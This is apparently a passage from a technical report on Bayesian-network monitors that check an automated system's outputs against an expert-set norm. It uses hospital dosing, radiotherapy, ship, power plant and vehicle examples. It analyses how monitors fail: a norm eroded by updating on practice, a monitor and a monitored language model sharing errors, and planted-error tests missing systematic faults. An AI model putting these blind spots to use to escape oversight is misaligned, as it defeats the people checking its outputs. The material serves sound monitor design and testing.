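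The simplest remedy is to treat each dose as a separate table. Even then, a weighted average may not fit. For the standard dose, the worst row is mild illness with impaired kidneys, at 0.05, and the best is severe illness with normal kidneys, at 0.99. Straight-line interpolation with one weight for each parent makes the two remaining rows add up to 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.04, whatever the weights are. The specialists gave 0.99 for mild illness with normal kidneys and 0.60 for severe illness with impaired kidneys, which add up to 1.59. Weights that match the 0.60 leave only 0.44 for the other row, so the monitor would flag the standard dose for patients with mild illness and normal kidneys.

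Before choosing a formula, the interviewer should ask in which direction each parent pushes the verdict, and then ask, "Is there any patient for whom it would be the other way round?" The answers are qualitative constraints that show where to divide the table. If one value of one parent is the exception in the 81-row table, the modeller can interpolate separately over its 27 rows and over the other 54. With InterBeta and parent weights, this takes 15 numbers, still less than a tenth of 162.

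### Which rows to ask about directly

An error in a filled-in row changes the verdict for a fully observed patient only if it moves the probability across the threshold. A team should therefore draft the table with a formula and spend the experts' time on the rows near the threshold. For instance, if the threshold is 0.9 and 12 of the 81 rows fall between 0.80 and 0.97, the interviewer can ask about those 12 individually.

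The interviewer should ask for the expert's number before showing the draft, since people tend to accept what is already there. The modeller should then put the answer straight into the finished table instead of feeding it back into the formula, because extra answers can make the formula less accurate. When Blomaard and colleagues gave InterBeta an additional elicited row from the middle of the ice table, the error of the simplest version unexpectedly rose from 0.23 to 1.03.

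A check limited to rows near the 0.9 threshold would miss some bad errors, such as the 0.44 for a mildly ill patient with normal kidneys. The experts should also see the rows for the most common kinds of patient and for every exception in the protocol. For these rows, it is often enough to ask "Should this be flagged?" instead of asking for a probability.

Cases with a missing test result need a separate check because their probabilities combine several rows of the table. In the earlier example, the standard dose for a mildly ill patient without a kidney test came out at 0.896, just below the threshold of 0.9. If the figure for patients with normal kidneys rises from 0.99 to 0.995, the result is 0.9005 and the dose passes, even though neither of the original rows (0.99 and 0.05) is close to the threshold. Sensitivity analysis finds such cases by varying the inputs and recording how much the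 result changes. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, present it as an aid to filling in a network's probabilities, and a team can use it on a rough draft to decide which numbers to revisit in a second interview.

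## Adding data and language models to expert judgement

Specialists' time is expensive, but a hospital can get numbers for its norm more cheaply from its own patient records and from language models. The standard statistical method for combining records with an expert's estimate works well for facts, but it can slowly turn a norm into a description of what the ward already does.

### Treating an opinion as a number of cases

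The method treats an expert's row as if it came from a group of imaginary patients, then adds the real ones. The number of imaginary patients is the equivalent sample size. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) interprets it as the number of cases the expert has seen since knowing nothing about the subject. The imaginary counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the expert is about the whole row. After the records come in, the new estimate for an output is

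updated probability = (n × p + k) / (n + N)

Here p is the expert's probability, n is the equivalent sample size, N is the number of records for that row, and k is the number of those records that show the output.

Few doctors could say what sample size n their opinion is equivalent to, but they can give a range for a probability. *Score and Information for Recursive Exponential Models with Incomplete Data* (2013) gives an example with a row of four probabilities, one of them 0.20 with a range of 0.10 to 0.30. The four ranges imply sample sizes of 24, 15, 24 and 15, and the method uses the smallest. These figures fit the formula n = p(1 − p)/d² − 1, where p is the estimated probability and d is the distance from p to either end of the range, treated as one standard deviation.

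Suppose the kidney specialist who gave 0.30 in the last row of the dose table adds that the probability could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40. If we read that range as one standard deviation either side of 0.30, the estimate is equivalent to n = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20 cases. If the specialist was 90% sure of the range, it is equivalent to about 56 cases, so the interviewer has to explain how sure the specialist should be that the range contains the true value.

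A norm needs a separate weight, expressed as a sample size, for each row of its probability tables, or at least for each table. In the recipe in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), the computer takes one sample size for the whole network and multiplies it by the probability of each combination of values. With 500 cases in total, severe illness in 40% of patients and impaired kidneys in 10%, the row for severe illness and impaired kidneys gets 500 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 20 cases, while the row for mild illness and normal kidneys gets 270. New data can therefore most easily override the experts' judgement about the unusual patients, for whom the hospital built the norm. *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls a single sample size "quite restricting" because people know some parts of a subject better than others.

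### How records wear a norm away

The hospital finds records of 80 severely ill patients with impaired kidneys, of whom 60 got the standard dose. The specialist's estimate of 0.30 counts as 20 imaginary patients, 6 of whom got the standard dose. The updated probability is (6 + 60) / (20 + 80) = 0.66. The monitor flags doses with a probability below 0.5, so it flagged the standard dose for these patients before the update and accepts it afterwards.

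The 0.30 represented what doctors *should* do. Correcting it this way would be sensible if it had been an estimate of what they do. The formula counts all 60 doses in favour of the standard dose, including any that broke the protocol. So Onnes's objection to monitors learned from data also applies to a norm that experts set and data then update.

If three quarters of such patients get the standard dose, 16 records are enough to raise the row's estimate to 0.5 and stop the flag. The specialist's opinion would have to count as more than 100 cases to keep the estimate below 0.5 after all 80 records. Even then, the estimate would eventually pass 0.5, because it moves towards 0.75 as records accumulate.

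The problem gets worse if doctors follow the system's advice and their prescriptions are then used to update the norm. A system that recommends the standard dose to everyone would stop being flagged after only eight prescriptions that follow its advice, since (6 + 8) / (20 + 8) = 0.5. Onnes's framework prevents this loop because people write the norm in advance and only the monitored system may relearn from its own use. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of erosion in a working monitor, so the concern rests on the arithmetic.

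### Which parts can safely learn

The network also contains plain facts, and there the records are often better than a specialist's memory.

| Part of the network | Best source | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are severely ill | records | the mix of patients changes |
| Share with impaired kidneys | records | doctors mostly test patients they already suspect |
| Blood results for a given kidney condition | records and experts | rare conditions have few records |
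| Kidney damage after a standard dose | records and experts | doctors may have given it mainly to stronger patients |
| Whether a dose is acceptable | experts | records show habits |

New data can justifiably change a verdict without any change in standards. In the earlier example, a standard dose for a mildly ill patient without a kidney test fell just below the threshold of 0.9 because 10% of patients had impaired kidneys. Suppose that the 10% was an estimate given the same weight as 50 observed cases, and that a representative sample of 200 patients includes 10 with impaired kidneys. The share falls to (5 + 10) / 250 = 0.06, the acceptability rises to 0.934, and the dose passes.

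The acceptability table can use counts too, if the hospital counts judgements instead of prescriptions. The specialist's estimate of 0.60 for a standard dose in severe illness with impaired kidneys is again weighted as 20 cases. If the drug safety committee reviews 30 past cases of this kind and approves 9, the updated figure is (12 + 9) / 50 = 0.42.

### Asking a language model for the numbers

When there are no records and no willing specialists, a language model can immediately supply a probability for any row of a network's tables. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They kept the graphs of 80 published networks from medicine, engineering, business and other fields, and had eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3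 and o3, fill in the probability tables. They then measured how far each result was from the published network.

The strongest baseline without data gave every value in a row the same probability. All the models without extended reasoning beat it. For seven of the eight models, asking about one value at a time and rescaling the answers worked better than asking for the whole row at once. The probabilities that models internally assign to the next word did worse than random numbers.

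A norm has to do much better than an even split, which with two doses puts 0.5 in every row and flags nothing. The published tables are also an imperfect standard, because some networks in the collection they came from use numbers that experts supplied or modellers invented for a demonstration. Nafar and colleagues add that the networks may have been in the models' training data, and that their result doesn't justify relying on the models' numbers alone in safety-critical uses.

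They also combined the models' numbers with data using the formula above. With three sampled cases, the combination came closer to the published networks than 30 cases alone did. At 10,000 cases, the data alone did best. In the main comparison, however, the model's estimates counted as only 1/N of a case, where N was the number of samples, so with 30 samples a single real record almost completely overrode them. The model mainly helped by filling rows that had little or no data. In a separate test on nine classification datasets, where the model's estimates counted for much more, they raised the average score with ten training cases from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of graph and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another.

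The weight matters because language models are bad at judging their own uncertainty. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics and had them give a 95% range with each answer. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%.

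A team that turned such ranges into sample sizes would trust the model far too much. An estimate of 0.30 with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.45 is equivalent to a sample of about 35 cases. If the model instead gives a range of 0.25 to 0.35, the same estimate counts as 322 cases. Hobor and colleagues could widen most of the ranges to roughly the right coverage, but only by using questions with known answers, which a hospital has for kidney disease but not for judgements about what is acceptable.

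Newer models still have this problem. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash build a diagnostic network, taking the variables from patient notes, the arrows from medical reference pages, and the noisy-OR strengths from its training. They compared its symptom probabilities with those of a network learned from a million synthetic patients. The average divergence was 0.38, only slightly lower than the 0.41 for random draws from a fitted bell curve. Uniformly random numbers gave 0.50.

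The finished network was also overconfident about its leading diagnosis. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, was 0.39 on the synthetic patients. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. A single correction fitted on training cases lowered the network's score to 0.22. Some of the overconfidence may come from the calculation, which assumes that each patient has only one of the diseases. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary when *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) treats lower entropy as an advantage of the language models' health networks over those from experts or data. Lower entropy means that the probabilities are more decisive, but they can still be wrong.

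### Asking for the graph

Language models can draw small, familiar graphs very well. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave o3 only each variable's name, description and distribution, then counted the arrows that had to be added, removed or reversed to correct its graph. The model reproduced a well-known eight-variable network for lung disease exactly. Its graph for a car insurance network needed 35.6 corrections on average, compared with 51 to 72 for three standard algorithms given 100 records. Its graph for CHILD, the heart-disease network from the flagging experiment, needed 21.6, or about one per variable, compared with 20 for the best of those algorithms.

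Textbook networks are a risky test of language models, since a model may have memorised them. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024), in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, found that some were too contaminated to use and that performance fell sharply as networks grew. Zhang and colleagues report that their own contamination tests suggest reasoning rather than memory. In either case, a model cannot rely on a memorised graph for a local norm, because none has been published.

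Mistakes in the graph seem to do more harm than mistakes in the probabilities. Saley and colleagues used their network to guide a small language model, Qwen3 4B, through simulated patient interviews, and scored it 1 when the right diagnosis came first, 1/2 when it came second, and so on. The average score was 0.55 with the automatic network and 0.54 after they swapped in the reference network's variables. Adding the reference arrows raised it to 0.67, and then adding the reference probabilities raised it to 0.70. The order of the swaps may explain part of this difference, and a result from diagnosis may not hold for monitoring. But if specialists have one hour to check a machine-made draft, the arrows are probably the place to start.

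### Written protocols and unwritten practice

The best argument for using language models to build a norm is that much of the norm is already written down. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 turned British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into if-then rules. Three clinicians independently checked each rule's conditions and recommendation, and the evaluation also looked for content that was not in the guideline. A hospital could use the same method for its kidney protocol. The method requires no guesses about probabilities, and a clinician can compare every rule with the sentence it came from.

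Applying a guideline takes judgement, even when it has been summarised faithfully. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), oncologists applied American cancer guidelines to patient notes, and in the 11 cases assessed by two oncologists, the two agreed on treatment only 64% of the time. A model that gives one confident answer where experts could disagree hides a choice that the hospital should make.

Language models can predict the unwritten customs of society at large surprisingly well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate various acts were in different settings, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 people did, and three later models beat at least 96% of them. The comparison favours the models, because they had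 to predict the average while each person gave a personal rating.

These are customs that millions of people share and write about. The study didn't test anything as local as what one ward does about borderline kidney results. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which even the best model often broke a hidden local rule. A model presumably can't report a ward's custom if it is in neither its training data nor its prompt. It will probably give the general custom instead, in the same confident tone.

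### When the norm and the system make the same mistakes

A monitor is useful only where its norm is right and the system is wrong. If a language model drafts the norm and the monitored system is also a language model, both may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

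Suppose a system gives 100 wrong recommendations, each in a case with three possible wrong options, and the drafted norm is also wrong in 30 of those cases. By chance, the two would favour the same wrong option in 10 cases. If they agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, they would do so in 18, and the monitor would pass all 18. The 60% rate comes from exam questions, and nobody appears to have tested whether it holds for norms.

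Polling several models doesn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

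Experts who are asked to validate a language model's estimates may anchor on them, as they would on any other draft. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) proposes that experts validate such estimates instead of supplying their own. It obtained nearly equivalent estimates from three models for a brain cancer analysis, but their agreement may be little more informative than a single model's estimate.

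## How Bayesian network monitors have performed

The CHILD experiment had no labelled cases, so it could not give a detection rate. Engineers have measured or at least tried out other monitors that use a Bayesian network as their baseline. Most of these networks describe normal behaviour, and most of the results are old enough to be considered historical.

| Monitored | Source of the graph | Source of the probabilities | Anomalies in the test |
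|---|---|---|---|
| radiotherapy plans, 2015–2023 | experts | hospital records | planted errors |
| simulated ships, 2007 | simulated data | simulated data | simulated, such as speeding |
| ships near Sydney, 2011 | records, with a few expert constraints | records | altered tracks |
| coal power plant, 2006 | sensor records | sensor records | real faults |
| automated car, 2024 | experts | experts' rules | simulated faults |

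The radiotherapy monitors are the closest to a hospital norm, because they check a treatment plan against the patient's diagnosis.

### Radiotherapy plans

Before a course of radiotherapy starts, a medical physicist checks the plan for errors. Kalet (2015) built a network at the University of Washington to help with this, described in *Bayesian networks from ontological formalisms in radiation oncology*. Kalet asked physicists what they needed to know to judge each part of a plan, and turned answers such as "it depends on the tumour type" into arrows that run from clinical findings to the prescription, and then to the machine settings.

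The probabilities came from 4,990 prescriptions in five years of hospital records. A single table for the dose, given the location and type of the tumour, would have needed over six million entries, so Kalet made separate networks for breast, lung and brain tumours. Kalet also had to leave out some variables the physicists wanted, such as imaging, because the records did not hold them in a readable form.

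For each test plan, Kalet entered the aim of the treatment, the tumour type and the side of the body. The network then gave a probability for each of six other values, including the total dose and the number of fields, and flagged any value whose probability was below a threshold. The dynamic rule of Onnes and colleagues is equivalent to this comparison, with 1/r as the threshold.

Kalet planted errors in about nine of the 600 values tested for each network (1.5%). One error prescribed 54 gray (the unit of radiation dose) for a brain patient whose treatment was meant only to relieve symptoms, though that dose is common when the aim is a cure. Another combined a beam energy and a technique that are each common but work poorly together in that part of the body. A separate limit on each value would miss both errors.

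A standard summary of such tests is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen error a lower probability than a randomly chosen correct value. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The last column of the next table follows from the other figures and the 1.5% error rate.

| Tumour site | AUC | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct values flagged | Flags that are real errors |
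|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brain | 0.98 | 0.177 | 100% | 6% | 20% |
| breast | 0.89 | 0.136 | 89% | 13% | 9% |
| lung | 0.88 | 0.157 | 91% | 21% | 6% |

Even the brain network, which caught every error, raised four false flags for every correct one. With six values per plan, it would raise about one false flag for every three plans, and the lung network would raise more than one per plan. If only one value in a thousand were wrong, about one in 60 of the brain network's flags would be correct.

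The detection rates are also uncertain. A monitor that catches only 72% of errors would catch nine out of nine about one time in twenty. Kalet chose the thresholds from the test results, and drew the test plans from the original records without saying that they were excluded from training. Both could have inflated the networks' measured performance.

The thresholds that worked here are weak evidence against using 1/r as a threshold. The records contain 329 different total doses, and even if a network listed only 50 of them, 1/r would be 0.02, far below those thresholds. But Kalet used one threshold for all six values, and the best one for dose alone might be lower.

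Six human experts judged ten of the brain plans and reached an AUC of 0.90. Kalet doesn't treat this result as proof that the network is better than the experts, because they saw only the few facts that the network used, which may have lowered their score.

*Characterization of a Bayesian network-based radiotherapy plan verification model* (2019) describes a larger version with 29 variables and 51,540 cases. The researchers based the planted errors on incident reports and held out 500 cases for testing. The AUC was 0.82 with two years of training data, 0.85 with three, 0.89 with four and 0.88 with five. When they moved the four-year window back in time, the AUC fell by 3% for each year, so they recommend yearly updates. Yearly relearning suits a model of practice, but it would gradually turn a norm into a description of practice.

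### Moving a network to another clinic

The Washington model did much worse at the Maastro clinic in the Netherlands, where its AUC was 0.68 on data from 5,238 patients. To catch 95% to 99% of the planted errors, it had to flag 84% to 90% of all values, so it would save the physicists almost no work.

*Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* reports a follow-up with a revised graph, for which experts from the clinics agreed on new arrows. The researchers planted errors in 5% of the test plans at Maastro, the University of Washington and the University of Vermont. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test clinic.

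| Trained at | Tested at Maastro | Tested at Vermont | Tested at Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastro | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Vermont | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Washington | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The two American clinics use treatment machines from the same manufacturer, and Maastro uses another make. For the number of beams, the network trained at Maastro had an AUC of 0.31 at Washington, so it usually gave the planted errors a higher probability than the values in Washington's correct plans. A network trained on data from both Maastro and Washington scored 0.83 at Vermont (the abstract gives 0.85), no better than one trained on Washington's data alone.

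These findings are about what clinics do, not what they should do, but they are good evidence for the premise behind local norms, that the same plan can be routine in one hospital and suspicious in another. A hospital that borrows another's network will probably have to redo much of it.

For the figures in the table, the network used every other value in the plan as evidence. When it used only the diagnosis and the aim of treatment, the AUC at Maastro fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The benefit of the extra evidence may not carry over to a program that writes the whole plan. When a person mistypes one setting, the network can detect the error because the other settings still belong to the right plan. A program that misjudges the patient, however, may choose settings that fit each other but not the patient. Using those settings as evidence would make each wrong value look normal. A norm for such a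 program should probably rely on facts about the patient that the program did not produce.

The University of Washington has also run a pilot in its clinic, using the network alongside a checklist of fixed rules. If a plan fails a rule, someone must act on it. The network gives an "alert" for values whose probability is below one threshold, which usually means that they are uncommon but correct, and a "warning" for values below a second threshold, which means that the clinic rarely uses them. The physicist then decides what to do. The pilot divides the work between rules and a network in the way that seemed sensible for a norm, but the account of it doesn't include the number of real errors the network caught.

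A monitor also has to get its data without disrupting the clinic. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, point out that chart-checking tools typically query the live patient database, which can put the data at risk or slow the system down during clinic hours. Their tool works from reports instead. A norm that queried the live database for a patient's kidney result each time the system recommended a dose would pose the same risks.

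### Ships, a power plant and outbreaks

Real anomalies are even scarcer at sea. Johansson and Falkman (*Detection of vessel anomalies*, 2007) tested their monitor on synthetic data and found it could detect a single ship doing something odd, such as speeding. They gave no detection or false-alarm rates, according to Mascaro, Nicholson and Korb (*Anomaly Detection in Vessel Tracks using Bayesian networks*, 2011).

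Mascaro and colleagues used Bayesian networks to detect unusual ship behaviour in three months of position reports from around Sydney harbour, covering 2,473 tracks from 544 vessels. They added data on the weather, ship type and nearby vessels. One network scored each moment of a track, and another scored the whole track using summary measures such as the number of stops. A ship that sails straight out, turns at a steady rate and comes straight home can be normal at every moment but odd as a whole. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.16, and combining them improved detection in a variety of cases.

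The researchers had no ship tracks known to be anomalous, so they altered normal ones to see how the scores changed. They set no threshold because they thought it would be arbitrary, and preferred to show operators the score. The score measured how improbable all the observations were together, so a rare type of ship in rare weather would score high even if it was behaving properly.

The learned networks were easy to read, and they contained arrows from the type of ship to the weather. These arrows cannot be causal, because a ship's type doesn't affect the weather, though the weather may well affect which ships put to sea. A non-causal link like this is easy to spot in a graph but would be harder to spot in a neural network, which *GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues, 2019) later used as the baseline for the same kind of tracking data.

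Nielsen and Jensen tested their power plant monitor on real faults. They had hoped to build the network with the plant's engineers, but the engineers could not specify the causal structure, the possible faults or the delays between cause and effect. So they learned a network for one coal mill from 9,600 snapshots of normal operation and flagged any moment with a positive conflict score.

They analysed the recordings of two faults before the engineers told them what had happened. In one recording, the score rose above 0 at observation 1,136 and stayed there. The engineers said a coal pipe had clogged somewhere between observations 1,100 and 1,144. In the other, the score was already positive at the start, and the engineers confirmed that the fault, in a temperature sensor, had begun earlier. In a third recording, very wet coal made the plant hard to control, but the monitor did not flag it.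 The engineers did not consider this a fault but would have liked to know about it.

Blind tests on real faults are better evidence than tests on planted errors, but two faults are too few to estimate a detection rate. The monitor could not identify the clogged pipe because the network had no variable for it, and it attributed the fault to the sensor that measures water in the coal. A network used as a norm has the same limit. If frailty makes a dose wrong and the network leaves frailty out, the monitor will attribute the error to something else or miss it.

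Disease surveillance differs from all of these because it assesses a population instead of a single case. Mascaro and colleagues describe a method by Wong and colleagues (2003), called What's Strange About Recent Events, which looks for changes in health data, such as a rise in flu cases or an unusual drop in decongestant sales. The baseline adjusts for the season and the day, so a number of flu cases that is normal in January can raise an alarm in July. This kind of monitor would suit norms about proportions, such as a norm that prescriptions be spread evenly across three antibiotics.

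### Expert rules for an automated car

The probabilities in the monitors described so far came from data. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor whose graph and probability tables both came from experts. It estimates whether an automated vehicle can still carry out a manoeuvre, such as keeping its speed or stopping. Each variable is the quality of one component or capability, rated good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Arrows run from components such as the motors to capabilities such as accelerating.

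The experts write if-then rules instead of stating probabilities, with one rule for every combination of the parents' values. For example, if the vehicle's estimate of its own motion is good, its braking is probably good and its acceleration is bad, then its control of speed is bad. The powertrain depends on four motors, so it needs at least 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules. The experts therefore still have to work through every row of the probability table, whereas shortcuts such as InterBeta let them skip most rows.

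Software then turns the rules into probability tables using fuzzy logic, in which a value can partly belong to a category. It numbers the four values from 0 to 3 and centres a bell curve on each. The height of the "good" curve at the position of "probably good" is the degree to which "probably good" counts as good. To fill in one entry of a row, the software takes each rule that leads to that outcome and multiplies the degrees to which the row's values match the rule's conditions. It keeps the largest of these products, then rescales each row's entries to add up to 1.

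The capability to accelerate depends only on the powertrain. Suppose the experts' rules give it the same rating as the powertrain, and the powertrain is probably good. The rule for "probably good" matches fully and scores 1. The rules for "good" and "probably bad" are each one step away. Schubert and colleagues gave all their curves a standard deviation of 0.3, so if each curve has a peak of 1, each of these two rules scores

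exp(−1 / (2 × 0.3²)) = 0.004

After rescaling, the table gives "probably good" a probability of 0.99, so at a standard deviation of 0.3 it is almost as definite as the rules themselves. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the neighbouring rules would score 0.36 each, and the probability would fall to 0.58. The uncertainty in the table therefore depends on the single curve width that the researchers chose for all the rules, not on how sure the experts were of any particular rule.

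To get a single score for each capability, Schubert and colleagues combine its four probabilities:

score = 0.5 + [P(good) + 0.33 × P(probably good) − 0.33 × P(probably bad) − P(bad)] / 2

A capability scores 1 if it is certain to be in the state "good" and 0.665 if it is certain to be in the state "probably good". The suggested rule is to exclude a manoeuvre if its score falls below 0.5.

The monitor was tested on data recorded in a real vehicle and altered to simulate faults on a straight road at 50 km/h. After one motor failed, the score for controlling speed while keeping up with the speed limit was about 0.54. It dropped as low as 0.34 when the satellite positioning also got worse. With two failed motors, it was below 0.34 even with good positioning and fell to about 0.27 once the positioning got worse. The scores for stopping stayed much higher, since a vehicle can brake without its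 motors. The monitor would therefore have the vehicle stop after both kinds of fault.

This behaviour is sensible, but the experts had more or less written it into the rules. They had rated a powertrain with three working motors as "probably good", and the score for accelerating was then 0.63, close to the 0.665 that this rating gives alone. The test shows that the software can apply the rules to a stream of vehicle data. It included no labelled situations and reported no detection or false-alarm rates, so it can't show whether the rules are right. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) describes a similar test of an earlier car monitor, in which a simulated car lost its satellite signal for 40 seconds and the estimated risk went up. The survey called for tests in real situations.

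Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only this one scenario and that covering many would take an impractical number of rules. They would not release a safety-critical system that relied on experts' intuition, and they want to replace the rules with models based on measurements. That makes sense for factual questions, such as how fast the vehicle can accelerate on three motors. But how much acceleration is enough for city traffic is partly a norm that somebody will still have to decide.

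As in the Utrecht framework, the prototype's verdict on the same fault depends on the situation, but it uses a separate graph for each manoeuvre instead of a context variable. Unlike the Utrecht monitor, it needs access to the system's internals because it monitors the vehicle's components.

### From unusual plans to unacceptable outputs

The radiotherapy monitors show that a network with an expert-drawn graph can detect values that are ordinary in general but wrong for a particular patient. A norm needs the same ability. The calculation is the same whether the probabilities come from specialists or from records, but the quality of the probabilities might differ. The radiotherapy networks used probabilities from records, so their detection rates don't show how well a network would perform with specialists' estimates.

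An automated system's mistakes would also differ in kind from planted errors, which imitate slips and so usually produce improbable values. The system in the dose example makes no slips and recommends the standard dose, the most common output, to everyone. A high AUC on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch a system that consistently ignores a local rule.

On the other hand, false alarms might be less of a burden, because slips are rare, while a system that ignores kidney function errs whenever kidney function matters. If one recommendation in ten broke the norm and the monitor had the brain network's rates, 65% of its flags would be right instead of 20%. This advantage would disappear once the developers corrected the system and violations became rare.

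Testing a norm this way also requires deciding in advance which outputs are wrong. Kalet called the planted errors "potential errors" because facts outside the network might justify some of them. A hospital can easily plant doses that its protocol forbids, but a list of fixed rules would catch those too. Doses that specialists would accept for some patients but not others are harder test cases, and the hospital can't label them without asking the specialists again.

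## Testing, explaining and revising the norm

A hospital should start with checks that need little of specialists' time, because that time is scarce and only specialists can label the hardest test cases. Nobody appears to have published a test of an expert-built norm on labelled cases, so the hospital has to adapt methods used to test related monitors, along with ordinary statistics.

### Checks before use

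The network's builders can begin with a walk-through. A modeller describes about twenty patients, gives the recommended dose for each, and asks the specialists whether the monitor should flag it. To avoid anchoring them, the modeller shows them the network's result only after they answer. The patients should include the most common kinds, every exception in the protocol and some with missing test results. A mismatch usually means that a table entry is wrong or an arrow is missing. If the specialists and the network agree on every patient, this shows only that the network does what its builders intended.

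The hospital can then create artificial violations that resemble the fault it expects. To imitate a system that ignores kidney function, a tester can take real cases in which patients with normal kidneys rightly got the standard dose and change only the kidney result, much as Mascaro and colleagues altered normal ship tracks. The tester should also change facts that are irrelevant to the dose, such as the patient's income, and check that the verdict stays the same.

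The hospital can estimate how much work the monitor will create by running it silently on ordinary recommendations and counting the flags per hundred. Tests with planted violations don't show this. Suppose the automated system recommends the standard dose to everyone, 40% of patients are severely ill, and 10% have impaired kidneys. With the earlier acceptability figures and a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises 10 flags per hundred patients if everyone has a kidney result, and 35 if only half do. Thirty of those 35 flags are for mildly ill patients without a result. The acceptability for these patients is 0.896, and the dose would be wrong for only about three of the thirty. A walk-through would include one or two such patients, so it wouldn't show how often staff would see this warning.

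The most expensive check is a blind review, in which specialists who did not build the network judge a mixture of flagged and passed recommendations without knowing which are which. The builders would make poor reviewers because they would bring the same assumptions they put into the network.

The review has to include passed cases, because reviewers can't estimate how many bad outputs the monitor missed from flagged cases alone. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewers find 60 of the 100 unacceptable. They also judge 90 of the 900 passed recommendations and reject three. That suggests the monitor missed about 30 errors among the 900, so it catches roughly 60 errors out of 90. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contains only three rejections. The 95% interval runs from 6 to 85 missed errors, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 41%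 to 91%. Sampling more heavily from passed cases that are near the threshold or have missing results makes better use of the reviewers' time, if the hospital weights the estimate to correct for the uneven sampling.

The amount of checking should depend on the harm a mistake could do. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, proposes rating how critical each variable in a network is and basing the required evidence on that rating. At the time, Douthwaite knew of no published work on Bayesian networks in directly safety-critical roles, so there was no established standard to follow.

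### How far a number can move before a flag changes

Sensitivity analysis shows how strongly a verdict depends on a particular table entry. The probability of any full combination of values is a product of one entry from each table, so a given entry x occurs at most once in each product. Adding up such products therefore gives an expression of the form a + bx. (When x changes, the other entries in its row must change too. If they shrink or grow in proportion, the expression keeps this form.) A conditional probability is one such sum divided by another:

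P(output | observations) = (a + bx) / (c + dx)

Software can find the constants by evaluating the network at a few values of x, then solve for the value of x at which the probability crosses the threshold.

Take again the severely ill patient without a kidney result in the original dose network, where q is the probability of impaired kidneys. The earlier formula for the standard dose simplifies to

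P(standard | severe) = 0.95 − 0.65q

The denominator here does not contain q, so the result is a linear function of q. Under the dynamic rule of Onnes and colleagues, the cut-off is 0.5, and the monitor flags the standard dose once q exceeds 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69. If the specialists estimated q at 0.10, the true value could be six times as high and the dose would still not be flagged.

Another observation can make the same verdict much more fragile. Suppose the patient has had a quick urine test, which is abnormal in 80% of patients with impaired kidneys and 10% of those with normal ones. Given an abnormal result, the probability of the standard dose becomes

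(0.095 + 0.145q) / (0.1 + 0.7q)

At q = 0.10 this is 0.64, so the dose still passes, but the monitor now flags it once q exceeds 0.22. A sensitivity analysis therefore holds only for the set of observations it was run on, and the team should repeat it for each common pattern of missing results.

The verdict for a mildly ill patient without a kidney result is even more fragile. With a separate node for acceptability, the standard dose has an acceptability of 0.99 − 0.94q, which falls below 0.9 once q exceeds 0.096. The estimate of q, 0.10, is just above that limit and alone accounts for 30 of the 35 flags per hundred in the silent run.

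Analysing entries one at a time can give false reassurance. If q were 0.09, this dose would pass at 0.905. It would still pass if q rose to 0.095, or if the acceptability for normal kidneys fell from 0.99 to 0.985. With both changes together, the result would be 0.896 and the monitor would flag the dose.

### What bnmonitor offers

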